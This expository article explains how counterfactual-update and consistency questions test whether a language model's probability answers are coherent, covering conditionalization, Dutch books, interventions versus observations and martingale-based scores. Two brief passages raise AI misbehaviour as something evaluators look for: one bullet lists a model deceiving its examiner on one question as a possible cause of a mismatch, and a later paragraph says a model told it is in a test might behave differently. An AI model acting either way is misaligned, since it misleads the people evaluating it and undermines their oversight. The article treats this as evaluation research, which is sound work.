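# Counterfactual-update questions as a test of whether an AI model's beliefs are coherent

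## What a counterfactual-update question asks

A counterfactual-update question has the form "suppose you learned X; how likely is Y now?" Researchers put such questions to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to test whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. Probability theory relates the answer to the probabilities the model gives without supposing anything, so researchers can compare the two without knowing what will happen.

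Take a model that forecasts the economy. An examiner asks how likely the central bank is to cut interest rates at its next meeting, and the model answers 0.40. Supposing a cut, it puts the chance of a recession in the following year at 0.50. Supposing no cut, it says 0.20. (The first figure is higher because central banks tend to cut when the economy is already weakening.) The bank will either cut or not, which leaves 0.60 for no cut, and so the answers imply a probability of recession:

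0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.32

But when the examiner asks directly about a recession, the model answers 0.45. The two figures differ by 13 percentage points, and they are inconsistent whatever happens to the economy later.

### The terms, with the same case

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and write it as a number between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* distinguishes unconditional credences from conditional ones. A conditional credence is a credence in one thing on the supposition that another is true, whether or not anyone ever learns that it is. It is disputed whether language models have credences, so it is safer to speak of their answers. The 0.40 for a cut and the 0.45 for a recession are unconditional answers, while the 0.50 and the 0.20 are conditional.

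To get an updated answer, the examiner instead tells the model that the bank has in fact cut rates, then asks how likely a recession is. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, introduces the news with "Here is something else you learned" and collects the probabilities before and after the news in separate calls to the model. If the cut is all the model has learned, the rule of conditionalization requires an updated answer of 0.50, the same as the earlier conditional answer.

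Conditional probability has an exact definition. The probability of a recession given a cut is the probability of both together, divided by the probability of a cut. Since the model gives 0.50 for the first quantity and 0.40 for the last, it must give 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20 to a cut and a recession together. The same step for the other branch fills in a whole table:

| | Recession | No recession | Total |
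|---|---|---|---|
| Cut | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| No cut | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Total | 0.32 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

Supposing a cut means keeping only the top row and rescaling it to sum to 1, so 0.20 and 0.20 each become 0.50.

The table is a probability distribution, meaning that it assigns each possible outcome a nonnegative number and the numbers sum to 1. A set of answers is coherent if at least one such distribution agrees with all of them. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses this definition and relies on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that answers are incoherent exactly when they expose a forecaster to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. The model's four answers are incoherent because the first three allow only the table above, which gives a recession a probability of 0.32.

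Any three of the four answers are coherent, however. An examiner who wanted to keep the 0.45 could raise the probability of a cut from 0.40 to about 0.83, the probability of a recession supposing a cut from 0.50 to about 0.83, or the probability of a recession supposing no cut from 0.20 to about 0.42. The arithmetic gives no reason to prefer any one of these changes. This model would have passed without the question about a recession supposing no cut, so a verdict of coherence also depends on how much the examiner asked. Andrews and Sarkar point out that adding events to the list can raise their measure of incoherence but never lower it.

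The residual is the gap between a direct answer and the value that the other answers imply. In plain probabilities it is 0.45 − 0.32 = 0.13, but many researchers prefer log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). On that scale 0.45 becomes −0.20 and 0.32 becomes −0.75, so the residual is 0.55. They prefer log-odds because a 13-point gap does not always amount to the same disagreement. Between 0.01 and 0.14 it separates a remote possibility from a realistic one, and the residual would be 2.78. Potash (2026) scores models this way in *Latent Coherence* and notes that going from 1% to 2% counts for as much as going from 33% to 50%. Independent pieces of evidence also add up on this scale. In the table, news of a cut raises the log-odds of a recession by 0.75, from −0.75 to 0. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would add another 0.75, bringing the probability to 0.68.

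Elicitation is the procedure by which an examiner obtains a probability from a model. It includes the prompt, the answer format, the session and how the software samples the model's words. If the examiner had asked all four questions about interest rates in one conversation, the model could have calculated 0.32 from its earlier answers of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.20, and the test would have measured little more than arithmetic. Potash therefore asks each question in a separate call, so that the model can't see its other answers. The interest-rate case would need five calls under his design, which also asks for the probability of no cut instead of assuming it is 0.60. Andrews and Sarkar also give each question its own session, but they do so because people who use these systems ask their questions in unconnected conversations. They request answers to four decimal places so that rounding can cause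 only very slight incoherence. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, adds that an examiner should assign the model one role for the whole batch, such as a weather forecaster, because it is unclear whether answers given in different roles ought to agree.

### Why evaluators want such a test

The usual way to grade a forecaster is to wait and compare the forecasts with what happened. This doesn't work for some of the most important questions, because nobody knows the correct answers.

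*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) deals with models that are better than people at a task. People cannot grade such a model's answers one by one, but they can often say how the answers should relate to each other. For example, a beginner can see that a chess position keeps its value when the two sides swap places, even if only a far stronger player could say what the value is. Similarly, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, and someone who knows nothing about football can check this. When a model breaks such a rule, at least one of its answers is wrong, though the examiner cannot tell in advance which.

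In forecasting, a model may already know more than its examiner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* estimates that leading AI systems forecast about as well as people with exceptional forecasting records, and few examiners could claim to forecast better than those people. The institute had to extrapolate because it last collected their predictions in 2024.

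Forecasts about the distant future are also hard to grade, whatever the model's ability. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, observe that long-range forecasts are important for decisions but that their outcomes arrive too late to be useful for grading. They built 3,000 checks from 900 questions that resolve in 2028, and an examiner can score a model on these checks today. Andrews and Sarkar looked further ahead, asking for probabilities about a stock's return on a single trading day two, five and ten years away. A test on past events has known answers, but the model may have read about them during training, as Paleka and colleagues warn. Some kinds of question also have few or no suitable past cases, as with pandemic forecasting before 2020.

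Conditional forecasts also can't be checked against an outcome if their condition never comes true. If the central bank leaves rates alone, nobody will learn whether 0.50 was a good figure for a recession after a cut. The forecasting site Metaculus lets people make conditional forecasts in pairs, and scores only the one whose condition comes true. In an example from Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs*, users thought it 56% likely that the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be below $1 trillion by 2025 if the search engine Bing reached a 5% market share by March 2024, and 44% likely if it did not. To be coherent, their overall probability of Alphabet being below $1 trillion had to lie between 44% and 56%, however likely they thought Bing was to reach 5%. *Conditional Series*, by the research organisation Ought, lists checking a forecaster's internal consistency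 among Ought's reasons for posting such pairs.

Andrews argues that examiners can generate large numbers of questions with known logical relations and score the replies for coherence without human labels. De Finetti's theorem implies that a set of answers that passes this check will also pass any other test of coherence on the same answers.

### Coherence is not accuracy

Such a test cannot show that the answers are reasonable. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150%. The forecast is absurd but perfectly coherent, because it is a probability distribution with all its weight on one outcome. Someone certain that the bank will cut interest rates and that a recession will follow would also pass. They would give a probability of 1 to a cut, to a recession supposing a cut, and to a recession when asked directly. Their answer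 about a recession supposing no cut is multiplied by zero in the sum, so any answer passes. The test cannot check that answer because conditional probability is defined by dividing by the probability of the supposition, and is undefined when that probability is zero.

A forecaster can also score well without strong opinions. Paleka and colleagues note that one who says 50% to everything passes three of their ten checks: that a question and its paraphrase get the same answer, that an event and its negation sum to 1, and that a direct answer equals the weighted sum of the conditional ones. The last is the check from the interest-rate case, and this forecaster passes it because 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.50. By the conditions they list, it would pass four more. It fails when asked for the probability that two events both happen, because its own figures give 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 and it again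 answers 0.50. Paleka and colleagues expect that a forecaster without a consistent picture of the world would find it hard to satisfy many different checks at once. That is a reason to use many checks, but the dogmatist would still satisfy all of them.

A model may also be incoherent even if it is well calibrated on many events, as Andrews points out. Being well calibrated means that things the model calls 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. Suppose the best available figures for the interest-rate case were 0.40, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.32. The model in the example would then have three answers right and one wrong, and it would fail the test. Another model that answered 0.90 to all four questions would get them all wrong and pass. Passing therefore rules out only one kind of error, although failing proves that at least one of the answers is wrong.

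### What a mismatch could mean

Andrews and Sarkar describe coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs. A mismatch such as 0.45 against 0.32 can therefore be interpreted in several ways.

- Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the 0.45 may be a chance result, like the election forecast that Paleka and colleagues imagine coming out at 48% on one run and 50% on another.
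- The wording may have moved the answer, which is why Potash puts some of his questions in three versions, among them "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that".
- The model may have misread the "if", whether by imagining a cut that someone imposes instead of one that someone observes, or because a phrase like "Given x, P" can yield a probability in more than one way, as it does in Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*.
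- Poor reasoning could produce the gap if the model understood every question but failed to weigh the two branches properly when it came to the direct one.
- There may be no settled belief about a recession for the answers to report, only a fresh reply to each prompt, a reading that draws support from Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, who studied whether models can keep an unexpressed state from one moment to the next.
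- Or the model may be deceiving the examiner on one question without adjusting its other answers to match, which Fluri and colleagues thought consistency tests might detect, on the assumption that consistent answers come more easily to someone telling the truth.

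## Supposing a fact, learning it and bringing it about

Comparing a model's conditional answer with its updated answer makes sense only if the rule of conditionalization is right, so that supposing X should move a credence exactly as far as learning X. In symbols,

P₂(Y) = P₁(Y given X)

where P₁ stands for the probabilities before the news and P₂ for those afterwards. The rule applies only if X had a probability above zero beforehand, and only if the forecaster learns X and nothing else that bears on Y. An examiner can easily break that last condition without noticing.

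The rule needs its own argument because the table for the interest-rate case constrains only the probabilities the model holds at one time. It doesn't show what the model should think tomorrow, after the bank has announced its decision. A forecaster's probabilities could be coherent both today and tomorrow even if the forecaster changed them for no reason.

### The bets against a forecaster who updates differently

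The best-known argument for conditionalization, devised by the philosopher David Lewis and first reported by Paul Teller in 1973, is a Dutch book in which a bookmaker places some bets before the news and some after it. William Talbott's *Dutch Book Arguments*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example with three bets that also fit the interest-rate case. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.40 to a cut and 0.50 to a recession given a cut, but plans to give a recession 0.60 on learning of a cut. A bookmaker who knows this can do the following.

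1. Before the decision, the bookmaker sells the forecaster a bet that pays $0.10 if the bank cuts rates. At the forecaster's own odds the fair price is 0.40 × $0.10 = $0.04.
2. At the same time, the bookmaker buys from the forecaster a bet that pays $1 if a recession follows, on condition that the bank cuts. The fair price is $0.50. If the bank doesn't cut, the bet is off and the bookmaker gets the money back.
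3. If the bank does cut, the bookmaker sells the forecaster a $1 bet on a recession at the new fair price of $0.60.

The forecaster's gains and losses are then:

| | Bet on a cut | Conditional bet | Bet after the news | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | −$0.04 | $0 | none | −$0.04 |
| Cut, then recession | +$0.06 | −$0.50 | +$0.40 | −$0.04 |
| Cut, no recession | +$0.06 | +$0.50 | −$0.60 | −$0.04 |

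If the bank cuts, the forecaster has sold a bet for 50 cents and bought it back for 60. The small bet on a cut spreads this loss, so the forecaster also loses if the bank leaves rates alone. The sure loss equals the gap between the two figures for a recession times the probability of a cut, or 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04. If the forecaster planned to move to 0.40 instead of 0.60, the bookmaker would reverse the two bets on a recession and keep the small bet on a cut the same. Brian Skyrms later proved the converse, that a forecaster who conditionalizes cannot be exploited in this way.

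The bookmaker has to know about the 0.60 in advance. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that a forecaster who ends up at 0.60 without a plan can't be exploited in this way, because the bookmaker wouldn't know which side of the conditional bet to take. A newer entry with the same title in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the argument shows, at most, that nobody should commit in advance to a different rule. This gap is serious for people but smaller for a language model with fixed weights, because an examiner can give the news to a copy of the model today and see the updated answer. Apart from the effects of chance and wording, such a model already has a rule for updating, whether or not anyone would call it a plan.

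### Reflection and memory loss

A second objection is that the same style of argument supports van Fraassen's reflection principle, which many philosophers reject. Under this principle, your probability for a claim today, on the supposition that you will give it a probability of r tomorrow, should be r. Today's credence should therefore be the average of the credences you might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely you think each one is. A bookmaker can inflict a sure loss on anyone who violates the principle.

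Talbott gave the counterexample of a woman who is 99% sure that she had spaghetti for dinner last night. In a year she will have forgotten the meal, and because she eats spaghetti about one evening in ten, she will then give a probability of 0.1 to having had it that night. Under Reflection, if she supposes now that she will give it that probability in a year, her present probability on that supposition should also be 0.1. But she remembers the meal, and her future forgetfulness is no evidence against it. David Christensen described a man who has just taken a drug that will convince him within the hour that he can fly. Other critics cited Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would impair his judgement. Van Fraassen (1995) replied to them with a defence that no longer relied on Dutch books.

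Briggs explains in *Distorted Reflection* that these cases matter for conditionalization because, if a sure loss doesn't make violating Reflection irrational, it is unclear why it should make violating conditionalization irrational. Briggs answers that the bets against someone who violates conditionalization lose that person money in every possible world, while the bets against someone who violates Reflection do so only in worlds where the person has the credences that violate it. Briggs therefore calls the first incoherence and the second self-doubt. Anna Mahtani objected that this criterion also counts some people who merely doubt themselves as incoherent. Her replacement leaves the status of conditionalization open, and philosophers have not settled the matter.

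Reflection is much more plausible when the person is only gaining information. *Superconditioning* (Huttegger, 2024) proved that a person's possible changes of credence can be represented as conditionalizing on something, perhaps something the person couldn't put into words, exactly when the earlier credences are a weighted average of the possible later ones. In the interest-rate case, a forecaster who is only gaining information, starts at 0.32 and would go up to 0.50 on news of a cut must therefore go below 0.32 on news of no cut. A forecaster who would instead go up to 0.40 on news of no cut isn't simply taking in information, however likely a cut is.

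Something like forgetting can also affect tests on models. An examiner who gives the news in a new session has to repeat everything relevant from the earlier prompt. Otherwise the updated answer rests on less information than the conditional answer, and the two may differ for the same reason as the woman's credences about spaghetti.

### News that the model only half believes

Richard Jeffrey, who called himself a Bayesian, denied that people should always update by conditionalizing. His *Bayesianism with a Human Face* gives the example of a recording of Shakespeare. You know that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and think them about equally likely. When you hear the voice, you become 90% sure that it's Gielgud. Something about the sound justifies the change, but you can't state it in a sentence, so you have nothing to conditionalize on.

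Jeffrey showed that conditionalizing on X is right exactly when you fully believe X afterwards and its relevance to everything else has stayed the same. When you become more confident of X without becoming certain, his more general rule keeps the old conditional credences and changes only their weights. Suppose a model hears that the bank has cut rates but gives the report only a 90% chance of being true. Its updated answer about a recession should then be

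0.90 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.47

and an examiner who expected 0.50 would be wrong to count this as incoherent. The examiner can check by asking, after the news, how likely it is that the bank has cut rates.

### Observing a cut and imposing one

Most people accept "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did", because they know somebody shot him. Far fewer accept "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have", which suggests that a second assassin was waiting. The first sentence is an indicative conditional. We judge it by keeping what we know about the actual world, including Kennedy's death, and adding one more piece of information. The second is subjunctive. We judge it by imagining the world going differently from some point onwards, so we can no longer take Kennedy's death for granted.

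In 1929, Frank Ramsey described how to assess an indicative conditional. He wrote that two people who argue about "If p, will q?" without knowing whether p is true are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and working out how far to believe q on that basis (quoted in Willer 2010, *New Surprises for the Ramsey Test*). Philosophers call this the Ramsey test. In the interest-rate case, it gives the conditional answer of 0.50. Willer notes that Ramsey's suggestion covers only suppositions that the person still regards as possible, so it leaves out most counterfactual ones.

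Lewis proposed a different operation, called imaging, for subjunctive suppositions. It moves the probability of each possibility in which the supposition is false to the most similar possibility in which it is true. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed another approach, based on causes. He writes do(X) for an outside intervention that makes X true without changing any of X's usual causes.

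The interest-rate case shows how much the difference can matter. A weakening economy makes both a cut and a recession more likely, so the state of the economy is a confounder, a common cause of the two events. The following figures are consistent with everything the model said about cuts and recessions, apart from its direct answer of 0.45:

| Economy and decision | Probability | Chance of recession |
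|---|---|---|
| Weakening, cut | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Weakening, no cut | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Sound, cut | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Sound, no cut | 0.48 | 0.05 |

In this table a cut helps a weakening economy, lowering the chance of recession from 0.80 to 0.55, and makes no difference to a sound one. Yet anyone who merely hears of a cut should become more worried. Nine cuts in ten come when the economy is weakening, so the probability of a recession given a cut is

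0.90 × 0.55 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.50

Now imagine that a new law forces the bank to cut whatever the state of the economy. The cut is no longer a sign of anything, so the chance that the economy is weakening stays at its overall value of 0.48:

0.48 × 0.55 + 0.52 × 0.05 = 0.29

The same calculation for a law that forbids a cut gives 0.41. News of a cut raises the probability of a recession from 0.32 to 0.50, but imposing a cut instead of forbidding one lowers it from 0.41 to 0.29. Imaging also gives 0.29 if we treat each row as a single possibility and assume that the most similar row is the one with the economy in the same state.

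The question "If the central bank cuts rates, how likely is a recession?" could refer to an imposed cut or to learning that the bank has made one. A coherent model could answer 0.29 because it imagined an imposed cut, then answer 0.50 when told that the bank had cut rates. The examiner would record a mismatch of 21 percentage points. If the model treated supposing a cut as an intervention and supposing no cut as an observation, its answers would be 0.29 and 0.20, which would imply an overall recession probability of about 0.24, compared with its direct answer of 0.32. If it treated both as interventions, the implied probability would be about 0.36.

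A small residual also does not show that the model understood the question as the examiner did. If a cut lowered the chance of recession by the same number of percentage points in both states of the economy, a model that treated both suppositions as interventions would pass with a residual of zero.

Most counterfactual-update questions are indicative, despite their name. "Suppose you learned that the bank had cut rates" means treating the cut as evidence, and the consistency rules apply to that reading. An examiner can make this meaning clearer by asking the model to suppose it reads about the cut in tomorrow's news. To ask about an intervention instead, the examiner can describe a law that forces the bank to cut rates.

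### When learning X tells you more than X

Even on the indicative reading, how someone learns a fact can carry information of its own. The Monty Hall problem is the standard example. A car is behind one of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat, and chooses at random if both have goats. This time he opens door 3.

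If the contestant only supposes that the car isn't behind door 3, doors 1 and 2 each have a probability of 1/2. After watching the host open door 3, she should give door 1 a probability of 1/3. The host would open door 3 half the time if the car were behind door 1, and every time if it were behind door 2. The two possibilities started out equally likely, so door 2 is now twice as likely as door 1. If the host had instead opened door 3 at random and happened to reveal a goat, the probability for door 1 would be 1/2.

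A contestant who ignores the host's method can lose money by conditionalizing. Gallow shows in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* that the theorem behind Lewis's argument assumes that no two of the things a person might learn can both be true. But "the car isn't behind door 2" and "the car isn't behind door 3" are both true when the car is behind door 1. If the contestant conditionalizes on whichever one the host reveals, her probability for door 1 will rise from 1/3 to 1/2 either way. A bookmaker can buy a $1 bet on door 1 from her for 33 cents beforehand and sell it back for 50 cents afterwards. She avoids the loss by conditionalizing instead on which door the host opened, since "the host opened door 2" and "the host opened door 3" can't both be true.

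Something similar can happen when an examiner tells a model a fact. The model is told that the bank has cut rates, and it also learns that someone chose to say so. Collins, Krzyżanowska and colleagues argue in *Conditionals and testimony* that experiments on people are a form of communication. Participants hear from a source who may be unreliable, so they needn't take everything at face value. They add that a remark such as "If it rains today, then you'll get wet" is likely to make the listener think rain more probable, although the speaker hasn't claimed that it will rain. A model might likewise take a question about a surprise rate cut as a hint that one is coming. Because examiners ask their questions in separate sessions, the hint would affect only some of the answers.

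Richmond Thomason's example concerns facts a person would be unlikely to discover. In Willer's version, a man says "If Sally is deceiving me, I do not believe it", because he thinks she is too clever to be caught. He can reasonably accept this conditional. But if he learned that Sally was deceiving him, he would believe it, so the second half of his sentence would be false.

The difference can affect predictions about other things too. Soria Ruiz (2017), in *Thomason (Un)conditionals*, imagines an office worker with very reserved colleagues who says "If my coworkers hate me, I have absolutely no idea". If they do hate the speaker, life will probably go on as before, but a speaker who learned of it might resign. Say that the worker would have a 5% chance of finding out this year, and would resign with a probability of 0.90 after finding out and 0.10 otherwise. Supposing that the colleagues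 are hostile, the probability of resigning is

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.14

After learning that the colleagues are hostile, the worker assigns a probability of 0.90 to resigning. The worker has made no mistake, because the new probability takes into account both that the colleagues are hostile and that the worker knows it. The worker's earlier probability of resigning given both facts was also 0.90, so conditionalization still holds.

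Philosophers disagree about what such sentences show. On the usual view, supposing something means temporarily adopting the beliefs you would have if you accepted it. Willer argues that this can't be right, because a rational person who believes that Sally is deceiving him also believes that he believes it. Anyone who supposed the deception in this way would therefore have to conclude both that he believes it and that he doesn't. Soria Ruiz attributes the difficulty to the sentences instead. The office worker would be ignorant of the colleagues' feelings whether or not they were hostile, so in his view the sentence only looks like an ordinary conditional. He also notes that the difficulty disappears when the sentence is about someone outside the conversation, as in "If Alice's coworkers hate her, she has absolutely no idea".

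An examiner has to choose between the wordings "suppose X" and "suppose you learned X". Both have the same correct answer when X is a public decision by a central bank, because one forecaster's knowledge of the decision doesn't affect the economy. The correct answers can differ when X is hidden or concerns the model itself. For example, a model asked to suppose that it is in a test it can't recognise should predict that it will behave as usual. If the examiner tells the model that it is in a test, it may reasonably predict something else.

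### How people respond to suppositions

People also give different answers when nothing justifies the difference. *Against the Ramsey Test* (2004) describes an unfamiliar coin you are about to see tossed. If it came up heads five times in a row, you would suspect it was biased and expect another head. But before the first toss you don't think "if five heads, then six". The paper uses the example against Ramsey's account, though it can also be read as a failure to follow the supposition through. Someone who gives a 1% chance to the coin having two heads, and otherwise thinks it fair, ought to raise that chance to about 24% on the supposition of five heads, which puts the chance of a sixth head at about 62%.

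In *Updating*, Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012) tested whether people judge probabilities the same way when they suppose something as when they learn it. Their first experiment used five decks of 20 cards, each card showing a dog or a duck and a green or yellow square. Forty Princeton students saw every card in a deck for about half a second, too briefly to count them, then shuffled the deck and drew one card face down. For half the students, the experimenter uncovered one part of the card, such as the animal, and asked how likely a given colour was. The other students saw neither part and answered the same kind of question after being asked to suppose, for example, that the card showed a dog. Each student in this second group got the same questions as the previous student, who had been in the first group.

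The average estimates were almost the same, 0.50 after learning and 0.49 when supposing. But the students who learned missed the true proportions in the deck by an average of 0.09, compared with 0.16 for those who supposed, and the learner was more accurate in 16 of the 20 pairs. In a second experiment, with 40 new students and more lopsided decks, the average errors were 0.13 after learning and 0.21 when supposing, and the learner was again more accurate in 16 pairs.

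The third experiment used questions about Bill Clinton's results in the 1992 presidential election. Students in the learning group watched the experimenter look up on a website whether Clinton had won or lost one swing state, then estimated the probability that he had done the same in another. Students in the supposing group answered matching questions without seeing any result. A control group estimated the probability for the second state alone. Each group had 20 students.

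| | After learning | While supposing | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean estimate | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Mean squared error | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

The supposition had almost no effect. The mean estimate of 0.53 was statistically indistinguishable from the control group's 0.51, while the learning group's 0.64 was clearly higher than both. A person who answered 0.50 every time would have an error of 0.25. The learning group was also better at distinguishing pairs of states where Clinton's results matched from pairs where they differed. Its average probabilities were 0.72 for matching pairs and 0.50 for differing pairs, compared with 0.55 and 0.48 for the students who supposed.

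Zhao and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a "deficit of imagination": people can't simulate what it would be like to believe the supposition. They ask the reader to imagine that lions have been found roaming the neighbourhood, and to work out in advance how likely other events would then seem. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments didn't test it directly. No student answered both kinds of question, so the results show differences between groups, not whether any one person's beliefs are coherent. The findings of the election experiment may also have another explanation, because each student in the learning group saw five real results during the session and by the last question had more evidence than the supposition contained. The card experiments are less open to this objection because each deck was new.

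However, people's direct estimates of conditional probabilities are sometimes more accurate than figures calculated from their other answers. *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability* (Zhao, Shah and Osherson, 2009) reports an earlier experiment in which 45 students briefly saw sets of coloured shapes. They estimated, for example, how likely a random shape was to be red, how likely it was to be a red square, and how likely it was to be a square assuming that it was red. By definition, the last figure should equal the second divided by the first. Where the true conditional probability was 0.33, the students' direct estimates averaged 0.35, but the ratio of their other two answers averaged 0.70. Where it was 0.89, the direct estimates averaged 0.82 and the ratio averaged 1.03, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1, though the difference in accuracy was not statistically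 significant in this case. The ratios were too high because the students tended to overestimate combinations such as red squares and to underestimate the larger group, such as red shapes.

These students had no reason to hide what they thought, so a mismatch in a model's answers is weak evidence of concealment on its own. The direction of the mismatch can help explain it. If a model's conditional answers stay close to its unconditional ones while its updated answers move, as in the election experiment, a natural explanation is that the model failed to think through the supposition. The updated answer may then be the better guide to what the model can infer from X, as it was for the students, though models and people may fail in different ways. If the conditional answers move further than the updated ones, that explanation doesn't fit. The model may doubt the news, or it may have inferred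 something from how the examiner delivered it.

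## The equations that link conditional and unconditional answers

To score a model's coherence, an examiner needs an equation that the answers should satisfy, a question for each term in it, and a measure of how far the answers are from satisfying it. The equations come from mathematics, but the examiner has to choose the measure, and different measures can rank the same two mistakes in opposite orders.

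In this table, X is a rate cut, Y is a recession in the following year and Z is a change of government after that.

| Rule | Equation | Questions to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Product rule | P(X) × P(Y given X) = P(X and Y) | a cut; a recession supposing a cut; both |
| Three-event chain | P(X) × P(Y given X) × P(Z given X and Y) = P(X and Y and Z) | a cut; a recession supposing a cut; a change of government supposing both; all three |
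| Law of total probability | P(Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X) + P(not X) × P(Y given not X) | a recession; a cut; a recession supposing a cut; a recession supposing no cut |
| Bayes' theorem in odds form | odds of Y given X = odds of Y × P(X given Y) / P(X given not Y) | a recession; a recession supposing a cut; a cut supposing a recession; a cut supposing no recession |
| Martingale property | P(Y) today = expected value of P(Y) tomorrow | a recession; a cut; a recession after news of a cut; a recession after news of no cut |

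Every rule except the martingale property follows from the definition of conditional probability. The martingale property also requires the forecaster to update by conditionalizing on the news.

### What each equation requires

In the interest-rate case, the model gives a probability of 0.40 to a cut and 0.50 to a recession supposing a cut, so it should give 0.20 to both happening. If it answers 0.30 instead, that answer would look coherent without the conditional question. Someone who thinks a cut is 40% likely and a recession 45% likely can coherently give any probability from 0 to 0.40 to both happening, depending on how closely they think the two go together. The conditional answer reduces that range to a single value, 0.20.

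The chain rule does the same for three events. If the model gave a change of government a probability of 0.60 supposing both a cut and a recession, it should give all three events together a probability of 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.12. Errors multiply, so if a model overstates each of the three factors by 10%, their product is about 33% too high.

The figure of 0.32 for a recession comes from the law of total probability, which works with any number of cases as long as exactly one must happen. Potash needs 1 + 2K calls for K cases, or seven if the bank might cut, hold or raise rates. He also checks that the probabilities of the cases sum to 1. A model that gave 0.40 to a cut and 0.70 to no cut would imply 0.34 for a recession instead of 0.32, even if both its conditional answers were right.

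Each answer limits what the model can coherently say next. De Finetti proved that, if the answers so far are coherent, the permissible probabilities for any further event form an interval, which may be a single point. *De Finetti for mathematics undergraduates* (Mundici, 2021) gives a short proof. For example, if the model assigns a probability of 0.40 to a cut and 0.20 to a cut together with a recession, it can coherently assign a recession any probability from 0.20 to 0.80. If it then says that the probability of a recession given no cut is 0.20, the only coherent probability for a recession is 0.32.

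Bayes' theorem requires questions that run backwards, such as "Suppose a recession follows; how likely is it that the bank cut rates at its next meeting?" The table in the first section implies an answer of 0.20/0.32 = 0.625. If no recession follows, the probability of a cut is 0.20/0.68 = 0.294. A cut is therefore 2.125 times as likely if a recession follows as if one doesn't. Multiplying the odds of a recession, 0.32/0.68 = 0.47, by 2.125 gives the odds of a recession given a cut, which are 1, or a probability of 0.50. On the log-odds scale, this means adding ln 2.125 = 0.75. The theorem comes from applying the product rule in both directions. Paleka and colleagues don't check it separately because their conditional checks already cover it.

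### The martingale property

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. The reflection principle requires the credence of a forecaster who is only gaining information to be a martingale. The resulting equation looks like the law of total probability, but it uses updated answers instead of conditional ones.

The equation constrains only the average of the updated probabilities. Suppose the model moves from 0.32 to 0.35 on news of a cut and to 0.30 on news of no cut. The expected value is 0.40 × 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.32, so the model passes, even though it should have moved to 0.50 and 0.20 to match its own conditional answers. A model that stayed at 0.32 after either piece of news would also pass.

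In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) define any system that predicts and updates as coherent if it has this property. They draw possible news from the system's own predictions, update the system on each draw, and compare the average of the new predictions with the current one. If the model in the interest-rate case moved to 0.60 on news of a cut and 0.25 on news of no cut, the average would be 0.39, which is 0.07 too high. They also prove that when a forecaster cannot lose more than it starts with, the largest share of its money that a bookmaker can be sure of taking is D/(1 + D), where D is the distance between the average and current predictions. For a yes-or-no question, D is the difference between the two probabilities, so the share here is 0.07/1.07, or about 6.5%.

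A system that makes large updates can also make larger systematic errors, so the incoherence ratio divides the squared gap by the variance of the updates. In this example, the ratio is 0.0049/0.0294, or one sixth. Dividing by the variance makes the ratio comparable across systems that differ in how strongly they react to news.

Another version needs only one answer before the evidence and one after it for each of many questions. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) fits a straight line to the updates, plotted against the starting probabilities. The slope should be zero, because a starting probability shouldn't predict which way the forecaster will move. A positive slope means the model tends to become surer of whatever it already thought likely. The score can miss predictable updates, since the slope would still be zero if every probability rose by 0.10. The slope also partly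 reflects accuracy, because the evidence doesn't come from the model's own predictions. A coherent but overconfident forecaster would tend to have a negative slope, as real evidence pulled its extreme probabilities back towards the middle.

*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the property to a case with no outside evidence. The model reads a growing list of its own answers to a question, and its probabilities shouldn't drift systematically as the list gets longer.

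### De Finetti's theorem

An examiner could add equations indefinitely, but de Finetti's 1931 theorem gives a single condition that covers them all. It states that a list of answers is coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against it.

One half of the proof assumes that a distribution agrees with the forecaster's prices. Every bet at those prices then has an average profit of zero under that distribution. Any combination of these bets also averages zero, so it can't lose money in every outcome.

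To prove the other half, Mundici draws up a grid with a row for each possible outcome and a column for each event. Each cell contains the forecaster's gain from selling a $1 bet on the event, which is the price, minus $1 if the event happens in that outcome. Suppose no choice of stakes makes every row add up to a loss. Then, by Gordan's theorem, a result in linear algebra, each row can be given a nonnegative weight so that the weights sum to 1 and every column's weighted average is zero. These weights are the distribution, because a column averages zero only if the price of its event equals the total weight of the outcomes in which the event happens.

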